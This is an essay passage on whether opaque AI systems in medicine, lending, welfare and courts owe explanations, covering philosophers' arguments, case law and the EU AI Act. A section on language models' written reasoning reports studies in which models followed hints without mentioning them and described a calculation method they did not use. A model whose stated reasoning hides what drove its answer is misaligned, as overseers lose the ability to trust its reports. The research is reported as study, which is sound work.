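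In 2026, Hatherley also defended post hoc explanations, in a paper with Munch and Bjerring. They accept that these explanations only approximate what the network does, but deny that this makes them useless, since scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false. They argue that doctors need *functional* understanding, such as being able to predict how the output would change if the patient's details were different. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations improved people's ability to make such predictions. They would also tell doctors who built the system, how the developers tried to avoid bias and where the system is known to fail.

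One of their own examples suggests that good explanations can be told from bad ones by whether they help people predict what the decision-maker will do next. A manager turns down a proposal, saying that there is no money for it. That is true and a good reason, but he really fears that the change would affect his job, and he would still say no if the money turned up. His stated reason justifies the decision, but nobody could use it to predict what he will do next.

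Researchers can look for the same mismatch in explanations of AI outputs, using tests like those that Peters lists. Some explanations will pass and others will fail, so it is too sweeping to call them all "ersatz understanding". But this defence covers only explanations that someone has tested, and it isn't enough for an explanation to look convincing. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring themselves mention a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained networks. Measures of explanation quality can also mislead. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged some explanations, two established measures rated the damaged versions higher than the originals.

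### The written reasoning of language models

Many large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems better than a list of scores. Given a patient's history, a model might list the symptoms, rule out two diseases and settle on a third. The model generates each word partly from the words it has already written, so this reasoning can affect the answer, unlike an explanation that a second program adds afterwards. But the answer may also depend on things that don't appear in the text.

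To test whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. In the resulting paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better or worse.

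A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it has more difficulty doing a long calculation without written steps. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when models needed written steps to complete a task, they had much more trouble keeping the important ones out of their reasoning. A doctor might therefore trust the written reasoning to give a fuller account of a complicated dose calculation than of a quick diagnosis. If the referral letter suggested heart failure, that suggestion could have decided the diagnosis without appearing in the reasoning.

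Other researchers try to read the network directly. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the school method of carrying the one. They wrote that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring call such research promising, but do not expect technology alone to solve the problem.

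A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it poorly explains how the model reached its answer, because it may contain reasons that justify the answer. If a model recommends stopping a drug and cites the patient's high potassium, the doctor can look up the potassium result and judge whether it supports the advice. She can do this whether or not potassium influenced the recommendation. However, a model may list only the considerations that favour its answer, and checking those will not reveal what it left out.

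### Answers that people can check directly

Sometimes nobody needs the reasons for an answer, because the answer is easy to check. If a computer outputs 1,009 × 1,013 as a factorization of 1,022,117, anyone can confirm it by multiplying, no matter how the computer found the two numbers or how often it has been wrong before.

Machine-checked proofs extend this to difficult mathematics. A mathematician writes a theorem in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step of a proposed proof follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. AI systems now write proofs in this form. If the checker accepts one, she can believe the theorem even if the AI fails 99 times out of 100 and nobody can explain how it found the proof. She may still want to understand why the theorem is true, but she can believe it without understanding why. She has to trust the checker, but people wrote it,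 and the core that does the checking is small enough for experts to examine. She also has to make sure the formal statement means what she intended.

Few medical outputs are like this. EchoNext's warnings come close because an echocardiogram can check them, but a patient with a low score may never get one. For the pneumonia models, the most important question was how patients would fare without intensive care, and hospitals could not ethically withhold it to find out. If a doctor admits an asthmatic patient who then recovers, nobody will know whether the patient would have died at home.

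## The case that accountability requires reasons

A doctor can check some AI outputs with another test, such as an echocardiogram for EchoNext's warnings. Someone who loses a job, a loan or a welfare payment because of an AI system usually has no such test. She can only dispute the decision, and to do that she needs to know what it was based on.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a system to find people it has overpaid, and 99% of the people whose payments the system stops were in fact overpaid. If it stops the payments of 10,000 people, 100 of them were entitled to the money. All 100 appeal, and so do 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. An official who knows only the system's record should expect about one appeal in six to be justified (100/595). She will be right most often if she rejects them all, but then none of the 100 will get their money back.

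If the engineers cut the share of mistakes to 0.1%, only 10 people lose their payments wrongly. But if the others appeal as often as before, only about 2% of appeals are justified. Greater accuracy therefore reduces the number of mistakes, but it also gives officials less reason to believe the people who are still wrongly cut off. If an official could see that the system had counted a dead husband's pension as the claimant's income, she could look up the pension and correct the mistake. Philosophers have used cases like this to argue for different conclusions.

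### A right to explanation

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares people in this position with Josef K., who in Kafka's novel *The Trial* dies without learning the charge against him.

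Vredenburgh draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights. On this account, a limit on what decision-makers may do counts as a right if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and imposes a burden that nobody could reasonably reject. The interest Vredenburgh has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to influence the rules they live under, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. People need this ability most in institutions that they can't avoid and in which others have authority over them.

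People may need an explanation, as well as evidence of unfair treatment, to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them, although he was qualified. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test, and that was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a complaint of discrimination. Most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father. An applicant who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score may not know that the employer was using it to measure trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure. Vredenburgh concludes that she needs to know the rule and the employer's reasons for it.

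Vredenburgh asks institutions for a high-level description of their rules and the main reasons behind them, rather than a full account of every decision. Institutions would also provide free experts to help people use this information, much as caseworkers help welfare claimants.

Australia's Robodebt welfare system shows how much a general description can achieve. It estimated people's fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work, and nothing in the other six, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. The government could then demand that she repay benefits she had rightly claimed while out of work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without learning anything more about how the system had handled their own cases.

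Robodebt's rule can be stated in one sentence, but a neural network has no such rule to publish. Vredenburgh suggests describing complicated systems through simpler models that imitate them, which is open to Rudin's objection that an imitation can misdescribe the original. When nobody can describe a system well, the right to explanation rules it out if it imposes serious harms or withholds things to which people are entitled, and those affected have no chance to understand how to comply with its rules. If the system distributes benefits, a rougher explanation may be enough, as long as all applicants are equally able to use it.

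The argument therefore seems to rule out courts using an opaque network to sentence people, however accurate it is. It is weaker for diagnosis, because patients can't change their heartbeats to comply with EchoNext's rules, and a wrong score isn't a penalty for breaking them. But when a hospital uses a score to decide who gets a bed, patients are in much the same position as welfare claimants.

### Explanations owed to the public

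Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, is more concerned with the people who hold power than with the people they make decisions about. Before tools like COMPAS, people could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Now the head of the company that owns the tool could do so by telling its engineers to change the definition of fairness it uses.

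Lazar thinks we should ask whether power serves good ends, whether its holders follow proper procedures, and whether they have the right to hold it at all. Accuracy bears mainly on the first question. A wise and kind dictator may make excellent decisions, but people still have a good reason to overthrow him.

Citizens can't settle the other two questions if they don't know how the powerful make their decisions. Lazar therefore proposes a *publicity requirement*, under which any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether someone is using power legitimately and with proper authority. Suppose a town lets a computer choose 100 residents at random as litter constables, notifies them privately and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up a can that you didn't drop. The town meant to give her authority, but Lazar thinks it failed because no one can tell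 whether she has it.

Lazar thinks officials owe explanations primarily to the whole community. If a decision was right on its merits, the person it concerns may have no complaint, but everyone else can still object to being governed without explanation. On this view, officials should be able to show what rules and data they used, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorised the decision, but they need not give a technical account of how a network works. Lazar also thinks that people should be able to see the evidence and reasons behind a decision against them, but the argument is mostly about whole systems. It would stop the benefits agency from running its system in secret, but it gives less help to the 100 people who want to know what went wrong in their own cases.

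Lazar accepts part of London's case. We can reasonably prefer an unexplained treatment that works better, because researchers can test it in trials and patients in a good health system can trust their doctors, who want the same outcome they do. Other uses of AI often lack these features. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because software predicts a new arrest, nobody can observe what he would have done if released. Some medical uses lack them too, as when an insurer whose interests differ from the patient's refuses to pay for treatment because of a risk score.

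### Public reason and medical devices

Public reason is the idea that laws and political institutions should be justifiable to everyone from some shared point of view, despite deep disagreements about religion and morality. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* traces it to Rousseau and Kant, and to more recent work by John Rawls and others. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure uses it to argue that organisations that automate decisions affecting people's well-being, rights or opportunities should be legally required to show that they can explain and justify those decisions. Since this duty would cover hospitals as well as courts, Maclure's argument, if sound, would establish more than Vredenburgh's and Lazar's do.

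Maclure also answers Zerilli and colleagues, who argued that human minds are as opaque as algorithms. Maclure replies that comparing one brain with one network leaves out the institutions in which people make decisions. A judge may not know why she found a witness convincing, but she has to hear both sides and give her reasons, and a higher court can reverse her decision. These procedures make up for some of what she can't see in her own mind. An unexplained score gives a higher court no reasoning to review. However, Maclure accepts that institutions might also supply the missing justification for an algorithm's output, and doesn't insist that the software itself be readable.

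Michael Da Silva, who works on law and philosophy, uses the same institutions to defend opaque medical AI, at least where the risks are fairly low. If public reason requires doctors to know how a system reached its output, it sets a standard that medicine has never met, as lithium shows, but opaque systems can be acceptable if all it requires is good reasons for allowing their use. Ethics boards review the trials, regulators judge whether a device is safe and effective, public health services compare its benefits with its costs, and professional standards limit how doctors use it. Where these checks are weak, he would strengthen them for drugs and other devices as well as AI.

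Da Silva would keep a system on the market even if a tool like SHAP gave a strange account of which features mattered, as long as the system had done well on varied groups of patients and its developers kept auditing it. Da Silva would treat the strange result as a reason for further research. That seems right for a screening test that patients can follow up with a scan. But Abulibdeh and colleagues' search for trials showed that few systems have passed all the checks this defence relies on.

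The defence is weaker when care is scarce. Da Silva argues that opaque systems can satisfy a widely used standard for rationing, which requires public decisions, reasons that those affected can accept as relevant, and a chance to appeal. But if a hospital has ten beds and its system ranks a patient eleventh, she will want to know why she came below the tenth patient. The hospital could publish its reasons for adopting the system, but those would not explain her ranking.

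### Explaining the institution

The published reasons for using a system can still be valuable, and many hospitals don't have them. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, think doctors need an *institutional explanation*, an account of why they should rely on this system for this task. It would cover who designed the system and what it was for, how practising doctors helped, which patients the developers tested it on, what values shaped its design, and how often someone will audit it.

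A friend of one of the two authors had gone through a gruelling course of chemotherapy that got rid of her cancer. Her doctors then told her that, according to an AI system, another round would make the cancer much less likely to return. They pressed her to agree, but could not tell her how the system was trained, which cancers it predicted best or when it was last evaluated. She was weighing the misery of more chemotherapy against the benefit. An institutional explanation, which covers such facts, would not have shown why the system made this prediction about her, but it would have helped her decide how much to trust it.

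Knowing how a system was trained can also give a patient grounds to object. Theunissen and Browning discuss a melanoma-detection system trained mainly on pictures of light skin. A dark-skinned patient who knows this has a good reason to ask for a second opinion, even if nobody can explain how the network classified her mole.

London's rule that hospitals may use a system only for approved tasks also gives people grounds for an objection, for example against a hospital that used the pneumonia model to decide whom to send home. But systems also make mistakes within their approved uses. The hospital has then done everything London asks, and it can justify its decision to use the system, while the patient still doesn't know what went wrong with her result. (Whether her doctor is liable is a separate question.)

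### One refused loan

The difference between the two kinds of reasons is easiest to see in a single case. Maria asks a bank for 10,000 euros. The bank's neural network puts her chance of defaulting at 14%, and the bank refuses anyone above 10%. It expects to make 600 euros from a borrower who repays and to lose 5,400 on one who defaults, so it breaks even when

600 × (1 − *p*) = 5,400 × *p*, which gives *p* = 10%

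At Maria's 14%, the bank expects to lose 240 euros (0.86 × 600 − 0.14 × 5,400). It can tell her all this without understanding the network. It can add that about 14% of past borrowers with her score defaulted, and that auditors check the predictions every year. These are good reasons for the bank to rely on the network, and they should satisfy its shareholders. But the bank could give the same reply to everyone with a score of 14%, including the 86% who would have repaid. Maria can't show that she is one of them, because the bank never gave her the loan.

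How she can use this reply depends on what went wrong. Perhaps her credit file contains a stranger's unpaid phone bill. To find that out, she needs to see her data, not an explanation of the network, although a hint about which of several hundred entries mattered would save her time. The bank can delete the bill and run the network again. If the new score is 7%, she gets the loan.

Or perhaps the data are correct, but Maria's internet browsing history counted against her. Lazar gives browsing history as an example of information that should not affect anyone's credit, even if it helps to predict who will repay. A list of the network's inputs would show Maria that it *could* have used her browsing history, but not whether this affected the decision about her. Buijsman argues more generally that someone may accept all the facts behind a decision and still dispute the reasoning, which she can't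 do without knowing what the reasoning was. This is one of Buijsman's reasons for keeping opaque systems out of roles in which they largely make the decision.

Maria may also accept the refusal and want to know how to qualify next year. The bank's reasons for trusting its network don't help her with that either.

The bank could help with both problems by changing one detail at a time and running the network again. It might find that her score stays at 14% without the browsing history, but falls to 9% if her credit card debt drops from 6,000 to 4,000 euros. Maria would then have something to check and a plan, though nobody would understand the network any better. But some other change might have worked as well, the bank may replace the network before she has paid off the debt, and the result doesn't tell her whether card debt *should* count for so much. The method also depends on inputs that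 people understand, unlike the individual voltages in an ECG.

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to search for what led the network to its decision. *Justifiability and AI* distinguishes the reasons that motivate a decision from the normative reasons that support it, and defends algorithms whose decisions people can justify. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that justifiable AI is what people need to challenge decisions, and that pursuing transparent AI would be a mistake. On this view, the bank might cite Maria's card debt as a good reason to refuse her, whether or not the debt had affected the network's output.

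Maria could dispute that reason, which is a real gain. But if the debt played no part in her score, she might spend a year paying it off only for the bank to refuse her again. Lazar also objects that a sound justification for a decision leaves the public ignorant of how the powerful actually reached it.

According to MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right to explanation because they think it is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Maria's case supports the complaint about targeting, but not dropping explanations altogether. She needs her file to correct the phone bill, while an explanation would help her most with the browsing history and her plans.

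### What the law has required

American credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. American employers have no such general duty to the people they reject, but according to Vredenburgh, discrimination law requires them to justify a hiring practice once its results show a troubling pattern. Vredenburgh thinks the difference makes sense because one refused loan usually matters more than one rejected job application.

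In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using a secret formula denied him due process because he could not test its accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that he could check the information that went into the score, which came from public records and his own answers.

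The court did set conditions. Judges must receive a written warning about the tool's limits, including its secrecy. They may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. A defendant can dispute those reasons on appeal. But a high score may sway a judge who then justifies the sentence entirely on other grounds, much as a language model can follow a hint that its written reasoning never mentions.

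Teachers in Houston had more success in court a year later. Their school district used secret software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. A federal judge rejected the claim that using the scores was irrational, because a government may rationally use an imperfect measure. But he let the teachers go to trial on their claim that the procedure was unfair, because they had no meaningful way to check their own scores. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

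The judge thus separated whether the district had good reason to use the software from what it owed a teacher who might lose her job. However, he was concerned with whether teachers could check that the software had calculated their scores correctly. A district that used a neural network could let them do this by publishing the weights, without explaining any teacher's score.

European law comes closer to what Maria needs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed about whether this was a right to explanation, as *explanation and the right to explanation* notes. The EU Court of Justice addressed the question in its February 2025 decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract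 costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment.

The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data in reaching the result. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

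A bank with an opaque network could give Maria the comparison about her card debt, and that might satisfy this ruling. The bank would have more trouble meeting the demand for the principles "actually applied" if those principles must be more than a list of changes that would alter the score.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, job applicants and claims for public benefits. Unlike the GDPR right in the Austrian case, it also applies when a person makes the final decision. But a bank could explain that the score was decisive, and that its limit is 10%, without saying much about why Maria scored 14%.

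Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, but the article would have little to apply to until the postponed rules took effect.

Article 86 does not cover most diagnostic software, regardless of the date, because the Act classes that software as high-risk under its medical device rules and the article applies to a separate list of uses. That list includes systems used to decide which emergency patients doctors see first. A patient could therefore ask for an explanation under Article 86 if such a system sent them to the back of the queue, but not if a system like EchoNext missed their heart disease.

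## The case for using opaque systems only in limited roles

Both sides usually imagine an opaque system answering the same question that a doctor or an official has to decide. Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks hospitals and companies can often avoid the dispute by giving the system a different job. On this view, people must be able to explain their decisions, but not every tool that helped them. For example, a hospital could let an opaque system suggest tests and leave the diagnosis to a doctor.

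### Why people who care about outcomes should want explanations

Buijsman first argues that even people who care only about outcomes have reason to want explanations. A system's accuracy doesn't guarantee good decisions, because people may misjudge when to follow its advice, and explanations might help them judge better.

Explanations might also help people correct mistakes. Tesla's driving software once took the full moon for an orange traffic light, and cars slowed down on the motorway. Anyone can guess what went wrong there, but most errors are harder to diagnose, and engineers who can't diagnose an error can do little except retrain the system on different data. A system that is slightly less accurate at first but easier to correct could lead to better decisions over several years.

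Most experiments have found that current explanation methods hardly improve people's decisions, which is an obvious difficulty for this argument. Buijsman replies that these methods often fail to help people predict what the system will do, so they probably don't give people much understanding. A few studies had better results with explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check. Buijsman's reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend largely on explanations that nobody can yet provide for most opaque systems.

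Buijsman therefore proposes avoiding systems whose output has the same or nearly the same content as the final decision, and looking for roles in which people can explain the decision without mentioning the system. Hospitals wouldn't have to wait for explainable AI. The proposal is also meant to satisfy Vredenburgh and Lazar, who think people are owed reasons even when outcomes are good.

### Which decisions need explaining

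Robbins (2019) had already argued in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the demand for an explanation applies to decisions, regardless of who or what makes them. Parents will ask a girl why she hit her brother, but if she suddenly starts dancing, "I don't know" is a good enough answer. It would be odd to require children in general to be explainable, and Robbins thinks it is just as odd to require this of AI in general.

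Some useful decisions need no explanation. When a bank's system suspects fraud and blocks a card, the customer can confirm that she made the purchase. When a system classifies a mole as malignant, the patient has a biopsy. Dermatologists struggle to describe what a malignant mole looks like, and Robbins sees no reason to expect more of software that recognises such moles better than they do.

Robbins would not use machine learning at all for decisions that do need explaining, such as refusing a loan, because of what Robbins calls a catch-22. An explanation is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable. A loan officer must know that an applicant's height is a bad reason to refuse her and that her debts may be a good one. But if the bank already knows which considerations are acceptable, Robbins argues, engineers can write them into an ordinary program.

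This goes too far, because a bank may know that debt is relevant without knowing how much weight to give it. The pneumonia researchers had a computer calculate how much each feature mattered, then used medical knowledge to find the results that made no sense.

### A sepsis tool that suggests tests

The first of Buijsman's three examples comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*. They interviewed six clinicians whose hospital used the Epic Sepsis Module, software that scores patients' risk of sepsis. All six ignored it. Most didn't know what to do next when they saw a high or low score, and one said that doctors who relied on it in the emergency department would usually be three to four hours late.

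Zhang and colleagues then built SepsisLab, which helps doctors choose laboratory tests. If some of a patient's results are missing, the program fills the gaps with many plausible values and measures how much its prediction varies. It estimates how much each missing test would reduce that variation and lists the five most useful. On past patients' records, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.79 without any laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with only the 9.6% of results that the program selected.

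A doctor who uses such a tool can tell her patient, or a colleague, that she diagnosed sepsis because of the test results. She understands those results even if the tool suggested the tests. She may not be able to say why the tool ranked one blood test above another, but an extra blood test does little harm.

The real SepsisLab fits this description less well than Buijsman suggests. It also shows the patient's current risk of sepsis and a forecast for the next four hours, so the doctor still sees an opaque answer to the question she is deciding. The evidence for its usefulness is limited. The same six clinicians tried a prototype on the records of ten past patients and liked it, but nobody measured whether it improved their diagnoses.

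Even a version of SepsisLab without the risk score could influence the diagnosis. Suppose a patient has rapid breathing and a racing heart, which could mean sepsis or a blood clot in the lung. SepsisLab ranks tests by how much they would reduce the uncertainty in its own sepsis prediction, so the ranking doesn't account for a scan's value in detecting a clot. A doctor who follows the list might skip the scan, diagnose sepsis and explain the diagnosis using only true statements, even though the scan would have changed her mind.

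Buijsman assumes that doctors will remain good at judging which tests a patient needs, and a doctor with that skill would notice the missing scan. But Zhang and colleagues warn that relying on such tools might make experts complacent. The proposal therefore works only if the doctor can explain her choice of tests as well as her diagnosis.

### Breast screening and the women nobody flags

In the second example, one radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram separately, and either can refer a woman for further tests. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, studied this arrangement in a trial called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists and the system read the mammograms of 55,581 women. Unlike the radiologists in MASAI, they did this first reading without seeing the software's results. The researchers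 could then work out how many cancers each combination of readers would have found:

| First readers | Cancers found |
| --- | --- |
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists (standard practice) | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

Two radiologists discussed every flagged mammogram, with the AI's scores and markings in front of them, before deciding whether to recall the woman. Buijsman incorrectly writes that a flag from either reader sent her to hospital for more tests. The radiologists could tell her what they had seen, and if she needed a biopsy, a pathologist could explain the diagnosis from the tissue.

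Buijsman also thinks that reliance on the system isn't a problem in this design, but results from the discussion stage cast doubt on that. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), by the same researchers, examined that stage. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged and 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Of the women recalled, 22% in the first group and 3.4% in the second had cancer. For every 1,000 women flagged, the first group therefore had about 10 cancers from 46 recalls, and the second about 5 from 142. The radiologists may have trusted the AI too little, or they may have found the signs it picked up harder to see. In either case, they may have dismissed some of its correct warnings.

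Women whom nobody flags get a letter with a negative result. The table shows that a second radiologist was the only first reader to flag eight of the 269 cancers (269 − 261). If a hospital replaced her with the AI, those eight women would get the letter too. The remaining radiologist could tell them she had seen nothing suspicious, but nobody could explain why the AI had not flagged them.

Robbins's argument about moles has the same gap. A positive result leads to a biopsy, but a patient whose mole the system classifies as harmless may go home with cancer. Robbins also discusses a program that listens to emergency calls and recognises cardiac arrest with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators. Robbins argues that the program can't cause harm, because a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses would have been no better off without it, but worries in a footnote that operators may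 come to treat its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. If they do, some patients would have been better off without the program.

Hospitals can avoid this problem by using the system only to add checks. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023), the AI was an extra reader on top of the usual double reading, so two people had read every mammogram the AI didn't flag. This version of the design is the safest, but it saves the radiologists no work.

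Extra checks can also raise a question of fairness when they are scarce. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial in Stockholm that used AI to select women for an extra MRI scan. If there are too few scans, a woman who just misses one is in the same position as the patient ranked eleventh for ten hospital beds.

### Insurance claims that only a person can refuse

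Buijsman takes the third example from a 2019 paper by Zerilli and colleagues. A health insurer's system scores each claim and automatically pays those with high scores, and staff regularly check some of these payments. An employee decides the other claims without help from the AI. The company presents them to her as complicated cases that need human attention, and she approves many of them.

If she refuses a claim, she can tell the customer why, and he can dispute her reasons. Customers the system has paid have nothing to dispute. The company can justify those payments by pointing to the system's record, so this is a role in which Buijsman accepts computational reliabilism.

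The example shows that an institution can automate only one of the possible answers. A bank could do the same by approving low-risk loans automatically and having a loan officer judge Maria's application without seeing the 14% figure.

However, the system still affects the customers it doesn't pay. Two neighbours might make the same claim, and one might be paid that afternoon while the other waits six weeks for an employee to read his file. The employee can explain her decision, but not why he had to wait for it. Such delays matter little if they happen at random, but much more if the system regularly sends one ethnic group's claims to the slow queue. The insurer could detect this pattern by comparing the groups' waiting times, as Krishnan suggests for other kinds of discrimination. The employee's judgement may also not be fully independent, since she may realise that she sees only claims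 the system scored low.

### Is it enough to have a human in the loop?

In their review, Blackman and Veerapen found good arguments against *autonomous* opaque systems in medicine, which make decisions without a person, but no convincing argument against systems with a "human in the loop". A patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision and can appeal against it, even if the doctor's evidence included an unexplained output. Blackman and Veerapen think many critics of opaque AI are really objecting to automated decisions.

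Supporters of this view compare an AI output to a clinical practice guideline. About half of the recommendations in these guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors weigh them against everything else they know about the patient. But the experts behind a guideline can usually explain their reasoning, and a doctor can judge whether it applies to her patient.

Each side accepts a use of opaque systems that the other opposes. Blackman and Veerapen would let a doctor receive an unexplained diagnosis as long as she weighed it against other evidence, which is the kind of arrangement Buijsman most wants to avoid. Buijsman accepts the insurer's automatic payments, although no person makes those decisions.

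Buijsman's line seems better placed, because a doctor can be in the loop and still approve whatever the system recommends. One way to check whether she has her own reasons is to ask if she could defend her decision without the system's output. A doctor could defend a sepsis diagnosis based on blood tests, but not a decision to stop a patient's treatment because of an unexplained prognosis. With EchoNext, a clinician could defend a diagnosis that an echocardiogram had confirmed, but not a decision to skip the echocardiogram because of a low score.

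### How much accuracy limited roles cost

Blackman and Veerapen point out that if developers may use only explainable algorithms, the best one available will be no better than the best algorithm of any kind. Likewise, a hospital that rules out some roles for AI can do no better than it would by choosing the best of all possible roles, and it may do worse.

In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and the AI together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, because each noticed some that the other missed. Using the AI only alongside a radiologist takes the radiologist's time, which may stop being worthwhile if systems improve until a radiologist adds little. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that one system reading alone outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists, and that in ordinary screening populations, AI performed about as well as radiologists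 had.

Letting either reader order a further test finds more disease but also causes more false alarms. Take the system from the first section, which catches 90% of ill patients and correctly clears 95% of healthy ones. Suppose a doctor catches 80% and clears 90%, and that their errors are independent. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, the results would be:

| Who can order a scan | Ill patients found | Healthy patients scanned | Accuracy |
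| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor alone | 80 | 90 | 89% |
| System alone | 90 | 45 | 94.5% |
| Either | 98 | about 130 | about 87% |

The last arrangement is the least accurate, but it misses only two ill patients. Accepting lower accuracy to miss fewer patients makes sense if the next step is an ultrasound scan, but not if it is surgery.

When a decision has no harmless next step, it is harder to restrict an opaque system to a limited role without anyone losing out. Suppose the insurer's employee wrongly refuses 20 claims a month, and the system would wrongly refuse only 12 of the same claims. If her reasons enable half of her 20 customers to get the mistake corrected, 10 people still lose money they were owed. If only two of the system's 12 could get theirs corrected without reasons, 10 people would lose out as well, so leaving the decision to the employee would harm no more people than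 giving it to the system. But if the system improved until it wrongly refused only six claims, fewer people would lose out under the system even if none of those six won an appeal.

Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, nobody can object to it on the basis of outcomes. The remaining objection is that the six customers would be given no reasons they could dispute. London could reply that keeping the employee in charge leaves four more people without their money.

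## Whether measured accuracy holds up in use

Like every argument from accuracy, the comparison between the insurer's employee and the system assumes that the system will make as few mistakes with future customers as it made in tests. Developers usually test a system on cases they kept out of training. In medicine, those cases tend to come from the same hospitals, machines and years as the training cases, but future patients may come from different hospitals and be scanned on different machines.

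*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases developers used to build a system and the cases it is later applied to. It can happen within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a network for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.76 on images collected up to February 2021, but 0.67 on a set from the same institution that ran until January 2022.

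### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released the first version of its sepsis model, which updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709 (67%). Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and of those 843, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics from their doctors.

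According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore do well, without any miscalculation by Epic, by recognising patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. Singh's team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after doctors had acted. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it reduces false positives. But raising the threshold can't catch any of the cases that the model missed, and would probably make it miss more.

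Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. To compare the sites, they set the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

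| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

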